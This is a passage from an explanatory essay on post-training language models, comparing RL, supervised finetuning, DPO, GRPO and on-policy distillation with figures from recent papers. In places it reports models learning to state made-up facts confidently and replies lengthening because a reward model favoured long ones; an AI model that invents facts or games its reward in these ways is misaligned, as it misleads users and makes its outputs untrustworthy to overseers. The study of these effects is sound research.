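Another reply is that RL needs problems of the right difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Pretraining used problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and RL never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had scored close to zero. RL could also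 carry skills over to a new setting, such as from zoo animals to schoolteachers, if about 1% of the pretraining data had covered simple problems in that setting, but it failed when the share was 0.1% or less.

The new abilities in this experiment were longer combinations of familiar steps. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found something similar using unusual arithmetic problems that can be solved forwards or backwards. The team taught some models one strategy and some both, and all scored about 80%. After RL on harder problems, the models with one strategy levelled off at 50% to 60%, while those with both exceeded 95% because they learned which strategy suited which problem. RL also made models better at carrying out strategies they already had, but the team saw no new ones emerge.

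### What newer tests say about the crossovers

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) questions whether many reported crossovers exist. Of nine public RL-trained models, including four used by Yue and colleagues, only one showed a statistically supported crossover. That result was narrow and did not hold after correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, because base models tend to write longer answers and reach the limit more often. In one pair, no crossover appeared with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but a statistically supported one appeared at 32,000.

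With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model, and two with 7 billion did not. One of the smaller models, the ProRL model, scored 11.4 percentage points above its base model with one attempt per problem but 2.1 points below it with 128. Longer training therefore does not reliably prevent this loss, though the result does not refute ProRL's reported gains, which were on other kinds of task.

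The loss came from a small group of problems. The base model solved two of the competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RL, the ProRL model solved one 105 times and the other not once. The two smaller models could no longer solve about 3% of problems, and on these they usually repeated the same wrong answer. Most other hard problems became easier, so RL had not simply favoured easy problems over hard ones.

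Yang also trained several versions of one small model and gave each up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. All four RL versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. By 4,096 attempts they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems, a gap small enough to be chance. A version finetuned on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and ended with 24 more problems solved. On the first attempt, however, one RL version gained 23 percentage points and the finetuned version only 12. A developer whose users see one answer would probably prefer RL, while one who can generate many answers and check them might not.

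The most recent papers still differ on whether RL expands a model's abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that it does not, because a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. One such drop is not strong evidence, since many apparent crossovers failed Yang's test. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that RL leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged and mostly improves performance on easy problems. Training on hard problems can enable the model to solve new ones, but the model also forgets how to solve some easy ones, which can hide the gain. On this evidence, RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable and sometimes extends them to problems just out of reach. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion weights, so the results may apply less well to the largest models.

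### Sampling the base model first

Before choosing a method, a developer can test whether a prompt is enough by writing several good prompts, sampling the base model many times with each, and counting how often the desired behaviour appears. If the behaviour has to last through long conversations, the samples should be whole conversations, because a prompt that produces a good first reply may stop working later.

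If a prompt produces the behaviour nearly every time, it is probably enough. Finetuning may still be worthwhile when the prompt is long, since distilling it into the weights avoids processing it on every call.

If the behaviour appears only sometimes, the model has the ability but does not use it reliably. A developer with a good checker can filter the outputs or use RL. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing RL tasks that the model fails at the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and reselecting as the model improves. With eight rollouts per problem, a behaviour that appears in 1% of rollouts will turn up in about 8% of groups, which gives RL something to reward. If it appears in one rollout in 10,000, fewer than one group in 1,000 will contain it, and finetuning on a few demonstrations first would probably save a lot of compute.

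If the behaviour never appears, RL has nothing to reinforce. The developer then needs to supply new information through demonstrations, a stronger teacher or further training on documents. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes staying with RL but ordering the tasks so that the model learns from ones it can sometimes solve before it is trained on harder ones.

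However, a model that never seems to solve a problem may just need more samples. After 300 failures in a row, a developer can say with about 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 1%. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 256 samples will contain no success 77% of the time, so a developer who stopped there could easily conclude that the model can't solve it. With 4,096 samples, the model would almost certainly solve it at least once.

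## How does training on demonstrations work, and where does it fall short?

The supervised finetuning (SFT) objective does not account for the model's original distribution, so each training example changes the model most at the tokens to which the model gave low probability, even if the example differs only in wording from what the model would have written.

### The loss for one token

For a prompt x and a demonstrated reply with tokens y₁ to y_T, the SFT loss is

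L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

At every position, the model predicts the next token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, not from its own. If p(v) is the probability that the softmax gives to token v, the gradient of one token's loss with respect to the tokens' scores is

p(v) − 1 for the demonstrated token

p(v) for every other token

Training moves each score against its gradient, so the demonstrated token's score rises in proportion to 1 − p(v), and every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability.

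Suppose the next word in the demonstration is "However", and the model assigns probabilities of 70% to "But", 25% to "Still" and 5% to "However". The loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00, and the training step changes the three words' scores in proportion to −0.70, −0.25 and +0.95. If the model had already assigned "However" 90%, the loss would have been 0.11 and the increase in its score would have been proportional to only 0.10.

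"But" may have been just as good a word, yet training lowers its probability the most. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes models overfit the wording of a single reference answer. Training on three answers per question did not reliably fix the problem. It helped somewhat in mathematics, but accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 34.1% to 33.5%.

*InfoSFT* (2026) shows that the SFT gradient equals that of RL with a reward of 1/p for the demonstrated output, where p is the model's probability of producing it, and zero for everything else. An output with a probability of 5% would get a reward of 20, but the model would produce it only one time in 20, so the average update stays moderate. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes that the ordinary gradient on the scores remains bounded.

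The same paper notes that an unlikely token may be stylistic noise or dense technical content. SFT doesn't distinguish an unusual connective from the name of an unfamiliar drug. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) observes that SFT corrects the model most strongly where it is least clear whether the example is reliable.

### Where demonstrations come from

People can write demonstrations, but this is expensive when the task needs experts. Developers can also filter existing web text, which is how LIMA got most of its examples. It is cheaper to generate demonstrations with a stronger model. Stanford's 2023 model Alpaca, for example, learned to follow instructions from examples that an OpenAI model generated.

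A model can also supply its own demonstrations. In rejection sampling, it writes several answers to each question, a checker discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. The examples are then in the model's own wording, but the method takes many attempts when correct answers are rare and produces no training data when there are none. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes two compromises between outside examples and the model's own. One selects outside examples to which the model already assigns high probability, and the other rewrites expert examples in the model's style.

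### How errors compound

Robotics researchers call training on demonstrations behaviour cloning, and they identified one of its weaknesses long before chatbots. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that errs with probability ε at each step in situations like those in its examples. A mistake may lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the learner has no examples to follow and may err at every later step. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²ε instead of Tε.

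With an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, a learner that always recovers makes 0.1 mistakes on average in a 100-step task. One that never recovers makes about 4.9, and doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples that number.

Ross and colleagues proposed Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, as a remedy. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains on the growing collection of labelled examples. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the expected errors grow only in proportion to T. This condition matters because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, even a learner that can consult the expert cannot avoid quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that the observed gains from such methods may have causes other than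 the length of the task.

The problem appears in current models when they act as software agents, searching files, editing code and running tests over many turns. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to imitate a 30-billion-weight teacher. They measured the reverse KL between student and teacher in situations the student itself had reached. For the 4-billion-weight student, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 early in SFT, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued.

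In the team's version of DAgger, student and teacher take turns at random within each task, and the teacher's share shrinks over time. The teacher labels every turn, including the student's. The divergence then stayed near 0.10, and the 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% of the real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.4% after SFT. However, DAgger needs the teacher to be available throughout training, whereas SFT can use a fixed file of examples.

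### When the demonstrator knows more

A demonstration shows what was right for the person or model that wrote it. Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, pointed out that the human demonstrator may know more than the model being trained. In Schulman's ChatGPT example, this gap in knowledge is why a confident demonstration can train the model to make things up.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on unknown facts. They finetuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it never got right. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained on known facts only, accuracy stayed near 96%.

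New facts about plausible-sounding names did a lot of damage, while facts about random identifiers did almost none, even a million of them. If the model had simply learned to answer regardless of what it knew, both kinds should have done similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar stored items. This is good evidence about why models lose old facts, but weaker evidence against Gao's worry, which is about questions the model could never answer. The test used only questions it had been able to answer.

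Imitation seems to matter when a model is asked something it doesn't know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an analysis in which finetuned models answered unknown questions in a similar way to the unknown examples in their training data. If those examples state facts confidently, the model will probably make up facts and present them with confidence.

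### Style before substance

Alpaca and similar models made imitation look like a cheap way to match the best commercial systems. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) examined this by finetuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

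On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, more imitation data brought little or no improvement, and sometimes a decline. Imitation training did change the model's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before this training and 81% after, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

The team also tried a narrower dataset of 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. The table gives the scores on that test, where ChatGPT scored 31.

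| Base model | Before finetuning | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Narrow factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Even in 2023, imitation could improve a specific ability if the examples focused on it. But Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

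Base models have since improved, and so have demonstrations, which now include full solutions that a program can often check. Li, Qiang and colleagues kept only teacher runs that passed the software's tests, and SFT on these raised the 8-billion-weight model from 7.7% to 23.4% on SWE-bench Verified. This gain is hard to attribute to style, because a patch counts only if it works. The 2023 critique still applies to broad chat data and to evaluations in which people judge answers they cannot check, but it no longer supports a general claim that imitation fails to transfer skills.

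### Repairing the loss: PriFT

Some fixes reduce the influence of unlikely tokens by multiplying each token's loss by a weight. Dynamic finetuning (DFT) uses the token's current probability p as the weight, which changes the push from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For "However", which has a probability of 5%, the push falls from 0.95 to about 0.05.

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) found that weighting tokens by the current model's own probabilities creates a feedback loop. Tokens that are already probable get larger updates, become more probable, and so get still larger weights. PriFT instead takes the weights from a frozen copy of the model from before finetuning. Its simpler version, PriFT-prob, uses that copy's probability for each token as the weight.

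The other version, PriFT-mass, keeps or drops each token. It adds the probabilities of the demonstrated token and every other token that is no more likely, and keeps the demonstrated token if the total is at least half. If the frozen model gives three candidates 40%, 35% and 25%, their totals are 100%, 60% and 25%, so training would keep either of the first two and drop the third. This avoids giving most of the weight to tokens the model predicts with near certainty, such as function words.

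The team trained two models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. The table gives each model's pass@1 (one attempt) and pass@16 (16 attempts), averaged over five tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one attempt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 16 attempts | Qwen3-8B-Base, one attempt | Qwen3-8B-Base, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% | 29.9% | 66.4% |
| SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% | 23.2% | 55.0% |
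| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% | 36.4% | 57.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% | 36.7% | 63.8% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% | 39.2% | 65.6% |

PriFT preserved much more of the models' range than DFT did, though Qwen3-8B-Base still scored slightly lower with 16 attempts than it had before finetuning. PriFT also gave later RL a better starting point than SFT did. After the same RL training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 47.7% on one attempt when it started from PriFT-mass and 42.7% when it started from SFT. Computing PriFT's weights requires one extra pass over the data, which increases compute by a third when the model trains on the full dataset once, or by a sixth when it does so twice.

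However, trusting the old model's probabilities makes sense only if they are informative. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary SFT with an objective essentially equivalent to DFT. Before training, the models gave the tokens of mathematics solutions an average probability of about 0.8, those of medical reasoning about 0.5, and those of puzzles with letters drawn in text characters about 0.01. The alternative objective did better than SFT in mathematics and made little difference in medicine. On the puzzles, a model with 7 billion weights scored 35.2% with ordinary SFT and 0% with the alternative.

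Wang and colleagues did not solve this problem and list tasks with weak support in pretraining as future work. PriFT-prob in particular would give almost no weight to tokens to which the old model assigned near-zero probability. A developer can check for weak support with little compute by measuring the model's average probability on the demonstrations before choosing a loss.

### Repairing the examples: Finetuning with Sampling

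Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, leave the loss alone and rewrite the demonstrations. They want examples that preserve the expert's information but otherwise read like the base model's own writing. Their target distribution is

target(x) ∝ base(x) if x is equivalent to the expert's answer, and 0 otherwise

This is the base model conditioned on being right. Rejection sampling would produce it directly, and Karan and colleagues recommend that when the model succeeds often enough. For harder problems, they use a procedure that starts from the expert's answer:

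1. The base model reads the expert's solution and begins a version in its own words.
2. The procedure cuts this draft at a random point, and the model rewrites the rest with the expert's solution still in view.
3. It compares how likely the old and new drafts are under the base model without the expert's solution, with a correction for how easily the rewriting step produces each. It always accepts the new draft if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio.
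4. It repeats the rewriting ten times, then extends the draft by another block, until the answer is complete.

Ordinary SFT then trains the model on the finished drafts. The table gives accuracy on the new task for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter one in the other two subjects. "Simple rewrite" means the model put the expert's answer into its own words once, with no accept-or-reject step.

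| Task | Before training | SFT, expert answers | SFT, simple rewrite | SFT, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.3% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 66.0% |
| Mathematics | 31.5% | 24.3% | not reported | 49.5% |
| Medicine | 35.3% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.8% |

In mathematics, training on the original solutions made the model worse, while training on the sampled ones took it past the 45.7% that a standard RL method achieved. The gains seem to go beyond refining what the model could already do. In a chemistry experiment with a different model, Olmo-3-7B, success rates rose as high as 67% on some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

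In medicine, the simple rewrite did almost as well as the full procedure and took far less compute. The compute the full procedure needs for sampling grows with the square of the answer's length. By the paper's formula, an answer of the maximum length used, 1,856 tokens, requires generating well over 100,000 tokens. Developers only need to do this once per dataset, but they can't freely reuse the result across models, since Qwen did very badly on examples sampled for Olmo. The method also relies on the model to preserve the expert's content while rewriting it, which is easier to check for a numerical answer than for medical advice.

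### Where demonstrations remain the natural choice

Demonstrations suit behaviour that is easy to show but hard to score. A doctor would find it much easier to write a considerate reply to a frightened patient than to write a formula that ranks all possible replies. Even the chemistry task was awkward for RL, because it mixed multiple-choice questions with free-form ones such as balancing equations.

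Demonstrations also work well for teaching fixed formats. In the software experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model submitted a patch in 52% of its runs before finetuning. SFT raised this to 98% and RL raised it only to 53%, but SFT drew on 2,338 tasks while the RL run used 293.

SFT's large push on unlikely tokens is most useful for teaching new knowledge, as the letter puzzles showed. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned about 95% of its 8,000 new facts from demonstrations. The loss of old facts was largely avoidable. When the team added a penalty for moving away from the output distribution of an earlier snapshot of the model, the model learned nearly as many new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

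## When are preferences or rewards better than demonstrations?

Some behaviour is easier to judge than to demonstrate. Most people can tell which of two summaries is clearer even if they couldn't write a good one, and a program can test whether code works even if it can't write code. In such cases, a developer can train the model on judgements of its own attempts.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

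*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as starting from a model that can already follow requests, usually after SFT. People compare pairs of replies, and their choices train a reward model, which scores the language model's attempts during RL.

The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single score r for a whole reply instead of token probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction of which reply a person will prefer:

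P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead for A predicts that 73% will prefer A, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons, which is ordinary logistic regression.

The formula assumes that one scale can rank all replies. Suppose three raters rank three replies as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) notes that pooling raters with different views often produces such cycles.

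RL then maximises the score minus a KL penalty. As derived earlier, the best policy reweights a reference model, new(x) ∝ ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β). In RLHF, the reference is usually the model after SFT.

### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this formula for the reward:

r(x) = β ln [new(x)/ref(x)] + β ln Z

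Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that Z is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [new(chosen)/ref(chosen)] − β ln [new(rejected)/ref(rejected)])

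Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. As in SFT, the developer can train on a fixed dataset, in this case of comparisons, without a separate reward model or rollouts.

But without a reward model, nothing scores new replies, so the model gets no feedback on what it writes as it changes. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it falls even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. The lost probability then goes to replies that nobody compared. *LSC-DPO* (2026) notes that methods of this kind can over-optimise even without a reward model, as the policy moves away from the reference.

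### Judgements from an AI

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, suggested that a second model could score answers by checking whether they mean the same as one written by a person. The model being trained is then free to word its answer differently.

Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human judgements with a list of written principles. The model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against a principle and rewrites them, and is then trained on the rewritten answers with SFT. The resulting model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices help train a reward model for RL, though in the original version people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. A developer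 who wants a different prior can edit a principle and rerun the process without collecting new human labels, but any bias in the judge affects every comparison it makes.

### Checkable rewards and groups of rollouts

RL with verifiable rewards needs no reward model, since a program checks the answers. The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of rollouts, and the method gives each one an advantage:

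advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. With only one correct rollout, the advantages would be +2.65 and −0.38, so training reinforces a rarer success more strongly. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

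GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Once a token in a successful rollout has become, say, 20% more likely than when the model generated it, raising its probability further no longer improves the loss. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method used for InstructGPT, has the same limit but trains a second network to predict the expected score instead of using the group's average.

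### What a score can teach

One reason to use scores is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate in writing answers is at least roughly twice its error rate in telling valid answers from invalid ones, since to write only valid answers it must in effect reject every invalid one. This result doesn't guarantee a good judge for every task. Checking a long legal opinion, for example, may take as much expertise as writing it.

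Training on scores can also make use of mediocre replies. SFT needs replies worth copying, but a model can learn how to improve from a comparison between a poor reply and a worse one. *OffSeeker* (2026), on training research agents, pairs a model's two best attempts at each task with its two worst, which yielded about 21,000 usable pairs without expert demonstrations at this stage. Goldberg argues from learning theory that a teacher who leaves out important examples can mislead a learner that sees only correct answers, whereas a learner that tries its own answers will find out when they are wrong.

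A third advantage is that scores can be tailored to what the model being trained knows, as in Schulman's example of when ChatGPT should hedge. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

Suppose the model guesses wrongly in six of eight rollouts and admits ignorance in two. A reward that only distinguishes correct answers from everything else gives all eight the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward, which scores admissions between correct and wrong answers, gives the admissions an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong guesses −0.58. On a question the model usually gets right, with four correct answers, two admissions and two errors, an admission gets −0.30. The same reward therefore encourages admitting ignorance on the first question and discourages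 it on the second, without anyone having to find out beforehand what the model knows.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model answered without documents to consult. For the relabelled version of SFT, the team sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was correct. The last column gives the share of responses that were neither correct nor wrong.

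| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with unknown questions relabelled | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL, right or not right | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Relabelled SFT taught the model to abstain about as often as the three-way reward did, but the model lost far more correct answers. RL alone does not produce honest hedging. When the reward treated admitting ignorance like an error, the model stopped doing it altogether (fourth row).

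The size of the penalty for a wrong answer sets how confident the model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues show that if a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Wei and colleagues' penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a developer who wanted 90% would need a penalty of 9. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to state their confidence along with their answer, and add a Brier score to the reward. This score penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A model that is right 30% of the time loses 0.70 on average if it claims certainty and 0.21 if it says 30%.

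Rewards learned from people may have the opposite effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements and −1.86 to statements expressing doubt. A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT models made things up less often than the RLHF models. Wei and colleagues' results are better evidence for RL with an explicit reward for hedging than for RLHF in general. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against using their gains as a benchmark for other training runs, which differ in data, settings and how answers are checked.

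### Fixed pairs or fresh ones

A developer can also run DPO online, by having the current model write new replies at every step, scoring them, and applying the DPO loss to the resulting pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared online DPO with offline DPO and GRPO, starting each time from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems. For everyday requests, a reward model scored the replies, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair.

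The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 problems and results on two chat tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4o. The semi-online version made only one update every ten steps to the copy of the model that writes replies.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
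| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO helped, but methods that kept generating new replies did better on all three tests. The offline pairs came from the starting model, so they were on-policy at first but became outdated as the model changed. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, each ahead on one of the chat tests, so fresh data seems to matter more than the choice between these two losses.

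The data need not be completely fresh, either. In mathematics, updating the copy of the model that writes the replies only every 100 steps scored 58.9%, as good as updating it at every step. The same interval made training on chat unstable. Longer intervals let the developer generate many replies in parallel. The experiments covered only one starting model, so the best interval may differ for others.

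### Why learn a verifier first?

Online training's benefit is easy to explain when a program supplies correct judgements of new answers, but harder to explain when the reward model has learned only from the comparisons that offline DPO already uses. In that case, sampling more replies adds no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and DPO reach the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

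They then tested this on summaries, using Pythia models of several sizes. Both versions used the DPO loss and the same human comparisons, starting model and settings. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on those comparisons, and paired the best with the worst. Its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the team reduced the preference data.

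Swamy and colleagues propose that the rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, and that a network can learn a simpler rule from fewer examples. Training a reward model finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons. RL then has to search only among the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

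If this is right, the gap should close when judging is as hard as writing. The team tested two such cases. The first used summaries of only two words, and online training added about one percentage point. The second scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the model's version. To predict this score well, a judge must have memorised the references, and it could then write summaries by copying them out. Online training brought no improvement in this case.

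The evidence for other explanations was weaker. For example, if extra samples simply made the search easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped, but it made almost no difference. Still, two-word summaries may leave less room for any kind of improvement, and all the experiments were on one task. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap on tasks that need long plans, such as those software agents perform, but did not test any.

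### What rewards cost

A demonstration of 1,000 tokens gives the model a target at every position. A right-or-wrong reward gives one number for the whole rollout, so the model needs many rollouts to learn which tokens mattered. Generating those rollouts also takes compute. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and eight more to generate rollouts. They found no benefit from more than eight rollouts per prompt in GRPO. DPO needs only two per prompt for each training step, which saves memory.

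Using people or large models as judges throughout training adds further cost. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates and judges a batch of the model's replies before training, then mixes them with existing preference pairs. This gives some of the benefit of on-policy data without needing a judge during training.

A reward can also favour the wrong thing. Lambert describes the RLHF reward as at best a proxy for what people want. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, replies grew longer during training because the reward model scored long ones higher, and the team had to correct for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. Training on the chat reward alone also lowered the model's MATH500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on the chat and maths rewards together raised that score to 57.3% and gave an AlpacaEval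 win rate of 65.6%, so the loss came from what the chat reward left out and was avoidable.

RL's need for some initial success is also a drawback. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, roughly half the mathematics problems in each batch were useless because the model's attempts were all right or all wrong. For a model that never hedges, Goldberg suggests using SFT before RL to teach it to say "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such training, applied carefully, can make a model abstain more often when it should.

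### Choosing an SFT model as the start for RL

Demonstrations are therefore often the best preparation for rewards. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much demonstrations help on logic puzzles. They finetuned Qwen3 base models on correct solutions from a larger or equally large model, then ran GRPO on a different collection of puzzles. The table shows the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt after RL. The last column uses PEAR, a reweighted form of SFT.

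| Model weights | RL only | SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| 8 billion | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

But the model that scores best after SFT is not always the best starting point for RL. Zhang and colleagues compared a range of SFT losses, each followed by the same RL. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the highest score after SFT came from a loss that trained only on tokens to which the model already gave fairly high probability. After RL, the model trained with that loss scored lowest of all, below the one trained with ordinary SFT.

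They attribute such reversals to a mismatch between the demonstrations and what the model writes during RL. A token may look like a good step in a demonstration because the demonstrator could complete the solution from there. If the model being trained would almost never continue the same way, learning that token leads it into situations it can't handle. PEAR therefore weights each token's loss by the probability of the rest of the demonstration under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.72, the weight is about 0.03, before the limits that PEAR sets to keep training stable.

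On mathematics, PEAR raised average first-attempt accuracy after RL by 4 to 6 percentage points for three models and by 25 for a fourth, which had previously learned from a different family of models. On the logic puzzles, replacing half the correct demonstrations with wrong ones and training the model away from them improved the results further. Weighting each token on its own, without considering the continuation, gave worse results than ordinary SFT for three of four models. PriFT also weights tokens one at a time, but it gave RL a better start than SFT did, so the continuation may matter less when the weights come from a frozen copy of the model.

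*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found similar reversals from the choice of data and the length of training, using hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights. Eight passes over the same examples gave a better SFT score than two but a worse result after RL. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly, but RL then improved the model less. In one set of experiments, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final results.

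Kang and colleagues got better predictions from the loss on held-out solutions and from pass@k with a large k. Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k did not always rank SFT loss functions correctly, so it may work better for comparing datasets than loss functions. A short trial of RL is also unreliable, because the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. Kang and colleagues suggest at least discarding any SFT model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.

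## What does a teacher that grades every token add?

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) generates text, and a teacher model scores every token. This combines the token-by-token feedback of demonstrations with RL's use of the model's own outputs.

### How the scoring works

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post the AI company published in October 2025, describes the method as a small change to an RL program:

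1. The student writes a rollout, and the program records the probability the student gave to each token.
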